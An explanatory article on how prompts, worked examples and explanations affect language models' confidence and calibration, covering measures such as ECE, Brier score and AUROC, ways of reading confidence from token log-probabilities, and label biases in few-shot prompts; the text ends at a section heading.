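# How explanations in the prompt change a language model's confidence and calibration

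## Probabilities, prompts and calibration

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next in a text. Chatbots use these models to write replies by choosing one token after another. Since every token has a probability, so does every answer, and researchers often treat the answer's probability as the model's confidence. If a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, they consider it 90% confident in that answer.

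That reading is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that the number matches how often the model is right. For example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct.

The prompt, meaning the text a model receives before it starts writing, affects both how often the model is right and how probable its answers are. It can include solved examples, with or without reasons for their answers, and the model can write out its own reasons before it commits to an answer. These explanations change accuracy and probability, but not necessarily by the same amount.

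### From scores to text

At each step the network takes in all the text so far and outputs one score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example with a three-word vocabulary. After "The dog chased", the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car", and softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Raising a token's score by one point multiplies its odds against any other token by e, about 2.7. "Cat" scores one point higher than "ball", so it is about 2.7 times as likely.

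The software then draws a token at random in proportion to these probabilities, or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding). It appends the token to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model, and repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The loop never revises a token, so each one depends only on the text before it.

The model divides all the scores by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. At temperature 0.5 the toy model's probability for "cat" rises to 0.86, and at temperature 2 it drops to 0.50. Temperature changes the model's apparent confidence but not the ranking of the words, so a confidence figure means little unless it is reported with the temperature.

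The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it (see the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). Products of many small numbers quickly become tiny, so software usually reports log-probabilities, which are natural logarithms and are added instead of multiplied. The log-probability of "cat" is ln 0.659, or about −0.42. The confidence of an answer with several tokens can be measured in more than one way, such as by the product or some average of the token probabilities, and the choice affects the result.

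### Base and post-trained models

A base model has learned only to predict text. Its training loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and this loss favors calibration. Suppose a set of yes/no questions all look alike to the model, and "yes" is the right continuation for 60% of them. A model that puts 0.7 on "yes" has an average loss of 0.696. At 0.6 the loss falls to 0.673, the lowest possible value. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) build a theory on this point. They argue that a consistently overconfident model could reduce its loss through a simple adjustment, which long training should already have made. They also cite strong evidence that base models are calibrated on next-token predictions.

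However, the loss fits the model's probabilities to the training text, so they match the truth only where text of that kind usually continues with the right answer.

Developers turn a base model into a product through post-training on instructions, human preferences or rewards. Suppose a developer uses the same batch of questions, where "yes" is right 60% of the time, and gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that answers "yes" with probability p scores 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) on average. That is 0.52 at p = 0.6 and 0.60 at p = 1, so training pushes p toward certainty and away from the true rate of 60%. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make a general version of this argument for the main reinforcement learning methods, and argue that training on preferences sharpens probabilities in a similar way. They also point out that fine-tuning on example answers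 keeps the pretraining loss and its pull toward calibration, so the term "post-trained" covers models trained in quite different ways.

It is hard to tell from developers' documents how well the latest commercial models are calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included some.

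### One question, four prompts

Suppose we ask a model whether 91 is a prime number. (The answer is no, because 91 is 7 times 13.) We can phrase the prompt in at least four ways. The table shows one solved example for each style, but real few-shot prompts usually contain several, with a mix of answers.

| Style | Solved example in the prompt | What the model writes about 91 |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | none | No. |
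| Labels only | Is 57 prime? No. | No. |
| Explain-then-answer | Is 57 prime? 57 is 3 times 19, so the answer is no. | 91 is 7 times 13, so the answer is no. |
| Answer-then-explain | Is 57 prime? No, because 57 is 3 times 19. | No, because 91 is 7 times 13. |

The literature also calls the explanations rationales or chains of thought. For confidence, the relevant difference between the prompting styles is the text before the answer token. Here x is the question, D the solved examples, e the model's own explanation and y the answer. Without examples, the probability of the answer is P(y | x). With examples that contain only labels, it is P(y | D, x). In explain-then-answer, it is P(y | D, x, e), where e may be wrong. In answer-then-explain, it is again P(y | D, x), because the model's explanation comes after the answer, but D now contains explanations.

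The explanations in D can change accuracy considerably. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, compared the styles on OpenAI models of that time, with 6 to 32 examples per prompt. On synthetic reading puzzles, text-davinci-002 got 72.0% right with labels only and 86.9% with explain-then-answer. Answer-then-explain reached 81.1%, even though the model's explanation of the new puzzle came too late to influence its answer. Explanations sometimes lowered accuracy. When InstructGPT, an earlier model, had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 56.8% with labels only to 41.8% with explain-then-answer. Both models are obsolete, but accuracy swings this large matter to anyone comparing calibration across prompts.

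Reasoning models explain before they answer without needing examples in the prompt, because reinforcement learning has trained them to write a long working text, the thinking trace, first. The answer's probability is then conditional on everything in the trace. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the chance of being right before thinking, given only the question, from the chance of being right once a particular trace and answer exist. A confidence figure can only be checked against the one it is meant to estimate. For example, if a model solves a problem on half of its attempts, a confidence near 1 can still be appropriate on an attempt that worked.

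### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated if P(right | confidence = p) = p for every value of p. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, and it is possible at any level of accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the standard example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check.

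Using confidence to pick out wrong answers requires discrimination, the degree to which right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model that puts 0.99 on all its right answers and 0.98 on all its wrong ones has an AUROC of 1, however many it gets wrong.

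Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, collected published AUROC values for factual questions and found most of them between 0.70 and 0.85. To see what such values mean in practice, they simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. If this model withholds its least confident answers until only 5% of the remaining ones are wrong, it also withholds 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still withholds about 28% of them. Good calibration does not prevent this, because the model has the same confidence in some right answers as in some wrong ones.

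AUROC can also mislead when a test draws several answers to each question. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) warns that an AUROC pooled over all questions mixes two effects. Confidence may be higher for right answers than for wrong answers to the same question, or it may be higher on easy questions than on hard ones. Only the first effect helps in choosing among answers to the same question.

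Some authors use "calibration" in an unrelated sense, for corrections that remove a model's bias toward certain labels to raise accuracy. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two senses.

### ECE, the Brier score and reliability diagrams

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

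ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total number of answers. For example, a set of 100 answers might have 60 at 0.95 confidence and 40 at 0.60.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 too high | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 too low | 0.02 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.11. Average confidence is 0.81 and overall accuracy is 0.74, so the model is overconfident by only 0.07 on average. The two figures differ because the shortfall at 0.60 cancels part of the excess at 0.95 in the averages, while ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap. ECE therefore does not show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, so Michael and colleagues (2026) also report average confidence minus accuracy in *Confidence Calibration in Large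 Language Models*.

A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis and one point per bin. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. In the example, the point at (0.95, 0.80) lies below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence, and the point at (0.60, 0.65) lies slightly above it.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c of each answer and its outcome o, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

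Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better for both measures, but they reward different things. Anyone can bring ECE down to zero by replacing every confidence with the overall accuracy. Here is what that does to the 100 answers, next to a better correction that replaces 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.60 with 0.65:

| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.95 and 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.202 | 0.59 |
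| All set to 0.74 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.50 |
| Corrected: 0.80 and 0.65 | 0 | 0.187 | 0.59 |

The two repairs have the same ECE. The Brier score is only slightly better for the repair that keeps the difference between the groups, because the original confidences had little discrimination. The constant 0.74, which has no discrimination, also has a better Brier score than the original confidences, so a better Brier score, like a better ECE, does not prove better discrimination.

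Near-constant confidence occurs in real systems. Finlay and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model in several ways to state its confidence on math problems. One version, which stated its confidence before thinking, had an excellent ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508, barely better than chance. Another version, trained to state its confidence both before and after thinking, had almost the same ECE, 0.022, but an AUROC of 0.797.

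### Bins and sample size

ECE also depends on choices unrelated to the model, such as the width of the bins. If a single bin covered everything from 0.5 to 1, it would contain all 100 answers in the example, and the ECE would be 0.07 instead of 0.11. Opposite errors can cancel within a wide bin. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can make the calibration error look smaller than it is, but never larger.

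Small samples, by contrast, tend to inflate ECE. Even if confidence at 0.60 were perfectly calibrated, so that each of those 40 answers had a 60% chance of being right, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the 0.05 in the table more than half the time. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so chance gaps in different bins can't cancel out. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier, drew 200 predictions at a time, sorted them into 15 bins of equal width, and consistently got large calibration errors. Bins with equal numbers of answers gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width, and the best number of bins grew with the sample size. No choice of bins solves the problem completely. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator can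 be guaranteed to converge to the true error without some assumptions.

Language models repeat a few confidence values, which makes the ECE less reliable. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Most bins are then nearly empty, and the ECE depends on two or three of them. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two prompting styles, measured on a few hundred questions, may well be noise. At a minimum, a comparison requires scoring both styles on the same questions with the same bins and resampling the questions to get an interval for the difference.

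### How accuracy distorts the comparison

Even a precise ECE can mislead when the prompt styles differ in accuracy, as they usually do. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.90, whatever the prompt. It gets 65 out of 100 right with labels-only examples and 80 with explain-then-answer. Its ECE falls from 0.25 to 0.10 and its Brier score from 0.29 to 0.17, even though its confidences are unchanged and its AUROC is 0.5 in both conditions.

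Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the general formulas in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*. With constant confidence q and accuracy a, ECE is |a − q| and the Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). For an overconfident model with q above 0.5, both improve automatically as a rises. This helps someone who takes the 0.90 at face value, because it is now closer to the actual accuracy. It does not show that the explanations made confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

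Xie and colleagues gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, an extra round of reinforcement learning and tested it on seven tasks. ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.135, which they attributed to higher accuracy. Accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.6%, a gain nearly as large as the drop in ECE, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.806 to 0.809.

Yang and colleagues checked how common the problem is across pairs of models and found a correlation of −0.67 between differences in accuracy and differences in ECE. They then compared the models' calibration at equal accuracy. One method keeps only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Another reweights the more accurate model's answers so that its accuracy matches the weaker model's. They applied the same tests to models that can run with or without a thinking trace, which is close to a comparison of prompting styles. In some settings, controlling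 for accuracy reversed the ranking of the two modes in at least half of the cases.

In the 0.90 example, reweighting shows that the lower ECE under explain-then-answer came from higher accuracy. Counting each right answer as 0.8125 and each wrong one as 1.75 lowers accuracy to 0.65 and raises the ECE to 0.25, the same as with labels only. But reweighting can also unfairly penalize a prompt for being more accurate than the one it is compared with. If the model is right 80% of the time under a prompt and always reports 0.80, it is perfectly calibrated, yet reweighting to 65% accuracy gives it an ECE of 0.15. An accuracy-controlled ECE is therefore best reported alongside accuracy, plain ECE and AUROC.

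Some differences in calibration withstand the objection without any reweighting. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average. That should have lowered ECE, which strengthens the finding that ECE instead rose by 0.13. Putting the question in the model's chat format added almost another 0.03. These ECE values cover the probabilities of all four options, so they are not comparable with values for the chosen answer alone.

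Michael and colleagues found a large difference in calibration between groups of models with similar accuracy. They had eleven models guess a person's age at death from sex and current age, then state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. Five reasoning models averaged 54.2% accuracy and six chat models 52.8%, but the reasoning models had an ECE of 0.037 and the chat models 0.150. The 1.4-point difference in accuracy cannot account for this gap in calibration. The mere presence of an explanation cannot account for it either, because the prompt told all eleven models to reason step by step.

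## Reading a confidence from token log-probabilities

Suppose a prompt contains a multiple-choice question with options A, B and C, and ends with "Answer:". One run of the model gives a log-probability for every possible next token. To get the model's confidence in each option, we take the log-probabilities of the three letters, exponentiate them to get probabilities, and divide each by the sum of the three.

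| Option | Log-probability | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.36 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| B | −1.61 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| C | −3.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 0.95 | 1 |

The model puts the missing 0.05 on other tokens, such as "The" or "I". Dividing by 0.95 is called renormalizing:

confidence in A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B) + P(C)) = 0.70 / 0.95 ≈ 0.74

A has the largest share, so it counts as the model's answer, with a confidence of 0.74. Yes/no questions work similarly. Zhang and colleagues, for example, extract the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and take the larger one as the confidence.

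Many models have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space in front, and which one an evaluator reads can change the measured accuracy and calibration. The evaluator can end the prompt with a space and read the plain letter, or end it at the colon and read the letter with its space. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two on 15 open models. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, reading the letter with its space raised accuracy from 61.5% to 63.9% and cut ECE from 0.026 to 0.005. When the model reasoned step by step first, the choice no longer significantly affected accuracy, but reading the letter with its space still cut ECE from 0.064 to 0.038. Most of the other models also had a lower ECE with the space included.

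### What renormalizing hides

Now suppose the three letters have probabilities of 0.07, 0.02 and 0.005. Renormalizing again gives A about 0.74, but this time the three letters together have only 9.5% of the probability. The rest is on tokens that aren't options, so the model may be about to write "I think" or "Sure", or to refuse.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, measure this with the total probability M on the listed options. The leftover, 1 − M, cannot change which option wins if it is smaller than the lead of the top option:

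1 − M < P(top option) − P(second option)

In the first example, the leftover is 0.05 and A's lead is 0.50, so A would stay ahead even if all of the leftover belonged to B. The confidence is also fairly reliable, because A's probability would be 0.70 if none of the leftover were other ways to say A and 0.75 if all of it were. In the second example, by the same reasoning, A's probability could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.975.

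The total depends mostly on the format of the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models, including several versions of GPT-3. With lettered options and one solved example, all six put nearly all their probability on the letters. In tests on MMLU without solved examples, showing the options raised the average total from 0 to 67%. Adding the question raised the total by only 3 more points, but raised accuracy by 12. A high total therefore indicates that the model has picked up the answer format, but is little evidence that it can answer the question correctly. Two of the models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate with the prompt that left out the options, where the total was lowest. M is worth reporting next to the renormalized figure, since it requires no extra computation.

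### Answers with several tokens

Most answers outside multiple-choice tests have more than one token. If the tokens have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, there are three common ways to combine them:

joint probability = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

geometric mean = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n) = exp((ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

arithmetic mean = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n

The results can be very different.

| Token probabilities | Joint | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
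|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 0.9, 0.01, 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| ten tokens at 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.3, 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Only the joint probability is the probability of an actual event, namely that the model writes exactly this text. But it shrinks as the answer gets longer, as the third row shows. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, averaged over tokens for this reason, because harder programming problems need longer solutions and a sum of log-probabilities would partly measure length.

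The geometric mean, which is the exponential of the average log-probability, removes that effect, but a single improbable token still lowers it sharply. Such a token barely lowers the arithmetic mean. Both can overstate confidence when later tokens are predictable. For example, the last row could be a two-token name whose first token settles who is meant. The model has a 30% chance of writing that name, but the geometric mean is 0.55 and the arithmetic mean is 0.65, because both include the high probability of the second token, which only completes the spelling.

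The most accurate method depends on the test. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) scored full-text options with the largest GPT-3 model. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best continuation of a passage, joint probability was right 57.6% of the time and average log-probability 77.2%. On easy school science questions, joint probability did better, at 73.5% compared with 67.0% for the average.

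### Different wordings of one answer

A model assigns probability to strings of text, and one answer can be written as many strings. Suppose we ask for the most populous country in North America, and the model gives "USA" a probability of 0.35, "United States" 0.30 and "United States of America" 0.15. It is at least 80% confident in the right country, but anyone who reads only the probability of the string it wrote, "USA", will report 35%.

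Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. It can also change which option the model ranks first. They note that GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" here, but ranks "Canada" higher if "USA" is replaced by the rare form "U.S. of A." In another of their examples, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". The model is more likely to write "Bathtub", which isn't listed, and that leaves less probability for the right option.

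Dividing an option's probability given the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:" keeps a rare wording from counting against the option. This raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on a test of common sense from 61.0% to 66.7%. The ratio can rank options, but it isn't a confidence because it can exceed 1.

The direct solution is to add up the probabilities of all equivalent wordings, but Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that the full set is rarely known. Agreement confidence approximates this sum by sampling many answers and grouping those that agree.

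Lettered options avoid the problem because every answer is then a single token. Kadavath and colleagues consider it crucial that the prompt lists the options before the model answers. Their largest model was well calibrated when it gave only the letter of an option, and less so when it wrote the option out in full.

A related problem has no such fix. If the task is to name a civil rights leader, a model that can name dozens will give each a modest probability. The low probability reflects the number of correct answers, not uncertainty about whether the one given is correct.

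### Answers that come with an explanation

When a model explains before it answers, there are two stretches of text to measure. Answer-token confidence uses only the tokens of the answer y, and full-sequence confidence uses the tokens of the explanation e as well. With the geometric mean, they are:

answer-token confidence = (∏ⱼ P(yⱼ | D, x, e, earlier answer tokens))^(1/m)

full-sequence confidence = (∏ᵢ P(tᵢ | D, x, earlier tokens))^(1/n)

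Here m is the number of answer tokens, and t₁ to tₙ are all the tokens in the explanation and answer. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) define a geometric and an arithmetic version of each measure in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*.

Suppose a model outputs "91 is 7 times 13, so the answer is no," where the ten tokens of the explanation have a geometric mean probability of 0.80 and "no" has a probability of 0.99. Answer-token confidence is 0.99, and full-sequence confidence, the geometric mean over all eleven tokens, is 0.82. The 0.99 is conditional on an explanation that nearly determines the answer. Ma and colleagues found that answer tokens on math problems were often saturated, with probabilities close to 1 whether or not the answer was right.

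Full-sequence confidence reflects uncertainty about phrasing as well as about the steps. The model could equally have begun with "Since 7 times 13 is 91", so the first word may have a low probability for reasons unrelated to prime numbers. The answer itself contributes little when the explanation is long. It is one token in eleven here, and could be one in several thousand after a thinking trace.

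In answer-then-explain, the explanation the model writes affects only full-sequence confidence. A comparison of the two orders should therefore state which confidence measure it uses.

### P(True)

Another approach is to ask the model about a finished answer. The new prompt contains the question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and ends just before the reply. The confidence is the share of "True":

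P(True) = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False"))

Asking the model whether its answer is true avoids the problem of wording. A model is unlikely to write "U.S. of A.", but it can still give a high probability to "True" when asked if that answer is correct. This method requires a second run of the model over the question and the answer. Ma and colleagues tested a version that adds the true-or-false question to the end of the original output, so the model doesn't have to process everything again. This cut the extra processing by 88% with similar calibration.

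The method comes from the 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, who used base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. They began with human-written answers, taking the right option and a random wrong one from each multiple-choice question and asking the model whether each was true. The largest model was well calibrated, except that it was overconfident at probabilities near 0 and 1.

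Next they had the models judge their own answers, sampled at temperature 1, to trivia questions, arithmetic, missing-word puzzles, math word problems and programming tasks. For the word problems, the models judged a whole written solution, including its reasoning. This was harder. Without solved examples from the same task, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Twenty examples made it reasonably calibrated, but helped much less with separating right answers from wrong ones.

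The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than at judging their own. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary of what it rates as valid, or that the model may be overconfident about them.

They also tried showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. If the samples for the third US president are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington, the model can compare "James Monroe" with the other answers. This clearly helped with short answers, but helped less with code and math solutions.

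These results are encouraging, but they come from base models, and the few-shot examples came from the same test as the questions. Kadavath and colleagues warn that the methods may work less well on models with further training. Chatbots and reasoning models have all had such training, so their P(True) has to be checked separately.

### Option order and letters

A model may favor an option because of its position in the list or its letter. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual test, which moves the correct option through every position and leaves the question unchanged.

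*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) used this test on 400 legal questions, but showed three models only the answer options. A model that always picks the first position is right in one of the four placements, so choosing by position alone gives an average of 25%, however strong the preference. A higher average means the model recognizes the right option from its content. On these questions, the bias depended mainly on an option's position and secondarily on its letter.

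On ordinary tests, strong models are now largely unaffected by the order of the answer options. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Shuffling changed the result on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for frontier models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and on 25% to 30% for small models. The small models' accuracy stayed the same, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong, and there was no sign of a preferred position. A small model's confidence read from a single order is still unreliable, because another order would have changed the result on at least a quarter of the questions.

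*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) found that models fall back on an option's position when they have to choose among 100 options. Having many options also makes confidence too low for right answers and too high for wrong ones, according to *Self-Ensemble* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped, because even their largest model chose that option too rarely.

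The usual correction is to average each option's probability over different option orders. If an option gets 0.74 in first place, 0.50 in second and 0.56 in third, its averaged confidence is 0.60. Averaging requires one run per order and removes the effect of position, but it doesn't correct for an option whose wording suggests it is the answer.

### When the first token is not the answer

Reading a confidence from the first token assumes that the model starts its answer with an option letter, but chat models often start differently. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) describes two ways this causes errors. If the reply is "I believe the answer is A", the first token is not an option. If the reply is "A possible answer could be C", the first token is the article "A", which looks like a choice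 of option A.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a model's first token disagrees with its written answer. They had six chat models write full replies and used a trained classifier to extract the chosen option. On MMLU, the two answers differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama 2 7B and on 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B. Llama 2 7B's written answers were right 41.0% of the time, and its first-token answers 34.9%. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers generally score better. These models are old, but researchers can easily check for the mismatch in any model whose probabilities are available.

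A solved example in the prompt can distort first-token probabilities by raising the probability of the answer letter it contains. Wang and colleagues tested this on opinion questions with a template that ended in "Answer: C". The first-token method then picked C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, compared with 32% when the prompt simply asked the model to start with a single letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly.

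Cappelletti and colleagues suggest writing the start of the model's reply, for example "The correct option is:", and reading the next token. This raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B on MMLU from 33.9% to 72.1%. Most of that gain must come from reading the model's answer more accurately, since the model was unchanged. Qwen 2 7B, which already scored 68.9%, gained only 0.2 points. Calibration improved for all the models they tested.

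However, a prefilled reply prevents the model from explaining first. The measured confidence is for an immediate answer, which may differ from the answer the model would have reached with an explanation. To measure confidence in an explained answer, we must let the model write its explanation and then read the probability at the point where the final answer begins.

### Temperature

The renormalized probability of 0.74 for A applies at temperature 1. It would be 0.92 at temperature 0.5 and 0.51 at temperature 2.5. Some software reports log-probabilities before applying the temperature and some afterwards, so a user who lowers the temperature to get steadier answers may also inflate the confidence unintentionally. The safest option is to read probabilities at temperature 1 and to check on one prompt whether they change with the temperature setting.

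Changing the temperature can also correct poor calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human preferences was badly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. They caution that more intensive training could distort the probabilities in ways that a single temperature can't fix.

Temperature also affects full-sequence confidence by changing which tokens the model writes. An explanation sampled at a high temperature contains more improbable tokens than a greedily decoded one, so its average token probability is lower even when both reach the same answer.

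### Access to log-probabilities

All these methods need the model's probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary. Users of commercial models get only what the provider's interface returns, which may be log-probabilities for the few most probable tokens, for only the generated tokens, or for none.

A short list of top tokens is often enough for a lettered question. If the interface returns only the top two tokens in the first example, A at 0.70 and B at 0.20, then C can have at most the remaining 0.10, so the renormalized confidence in A lies between 0.70 and 0.78. The same method works for P(True) when "False" is missing. The range becomes too wide to be useful when the list is full of openings such as "I" and "Sure", because most of the options are then missing.

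In 2025, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for at most 20 candidate tokens per position for its chat models and none for reasoning models such as o3, while Anthropic's returned none at all. Providers change these rules from one model to the next, so the only reliable guide is the current documentation for a particular model. *Mind the Gap* tested only open-weight models because commercial interfaces don't provide scores for all possible next tokens, and Ma and colleagues also tested only open-weight models in 2026. Most detailed evidence on token probabilities therefore comes from models smaller than the leading commercial ones.

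When a provider hides a reasoning model's thinking trace or shows only a summary, users can't compute full-sequence confidence because most of the sequence is missing. Even if the interface returns a probability for the final answer, that probability is conditional on the hidden trace, and another run with a different trace could give a different answer with an equally high probability. Without usable log-probabilities, users can still sample several answers and count how many agree, or ask the model to state its confidence in words.

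## How labelled examples shift answer probabilities

The solved examples in a few-shot prompt change the probability a model gives an answer, even when they contain only labels. Examples with explanations contain labels too, so isolating the effect of the explanations requires comparing that prompt with one that has the same questions and labels in the same order but no explanations.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, showed how much the order of labelled examples can matter. They gave GPT-3 a few labelled examples and had it label sentences from film reviews as Positive or Negative. With four examples, reordering them moved the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54.3% to 93.4%. With two examples, accuracy was 88.5% when the Positive one came last and 51.3% when the Negative one came last.

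### Three biases

Zhao and colleagues traced this instability to three biases. The first, majority label bias, is a tendency to choose labels that are frequent in the prompt. If most of the examples are Positive, the model tends to answer Positive. The bias also affects answers that don't come from a fixed list. When the 2.7-billion-parameter model completed factual statements such as "Obama was born in", 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, when 24.7% should have. A single example can be worse than none, because the model often repeats that example's label. On DBPedia, a test with 14 topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% without examples to 25.9% with one.

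Recency bias makes the model favor labels near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the effect of the majority label. After three Positive examples and then one Negative, the model answered Negative nearly 90% of the time. On the factual statements, it gave the first example's answer 8.5 percentage points too often and the fourth example's answer 16.1 points too often.

Common-token bias is a model's tendency to choose words that are common in its training text, so it is present even without examples in the prompt. DBPedia has the same number of texts on each topic, but GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the topics, how often GPT-3 chose a label had a correlation of 0.67 with how common the label is on the web.

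Together, these biases often shift all the probabilities in the same direction. For one sentiment prompt, the model gave "Positive" a high probability even for many negative sentences. The probabilities still separated positive from negative sentences well, so raising the cutoff for answering "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 would have made the model 94% accurate.

### Contextual calibration

Finding the best cutoff normally takes labelled data. Zhao and colleagues estimate the bias without any, by replacing the new question with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should give every label the same probability for this input. Their method, contextual calibration, has three steps:

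1. Keep the examples D and put a content-free input x₀ in place of the question.
2. Read the probability of each label.
3. For a real question x, divide each label's probability by its probability for x₀, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

q(y) = [P(y | D, x) / P(y | D, x₀)] / Σₖ [P(k | D, x) / P(k | D, x₀)]

The sum runs over all labels k. With one prompt containing two examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being Positive. Suppose it gives a real sentence a 60% probability of being Positive.

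| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Probability for the sentence | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Ratio | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| Rescaled | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The answer changes to Negative because the model assigns Positive a slightly lower probability for the sentence than for an input with no content. The correction applies only to this prompt, so a different set or order of examples requires a new estimate.

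How much the correction helps depends on the content-free input. In a one-example sentiment test, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the input, and 79.0% with the average of "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string, the combination Zhao and colleagues used in their main tests. With four examples, the method raised the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9%. On sentiment, where the model was already 93.6% accurate, it added only 0.7 points.

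### Why removing label bias is not enough

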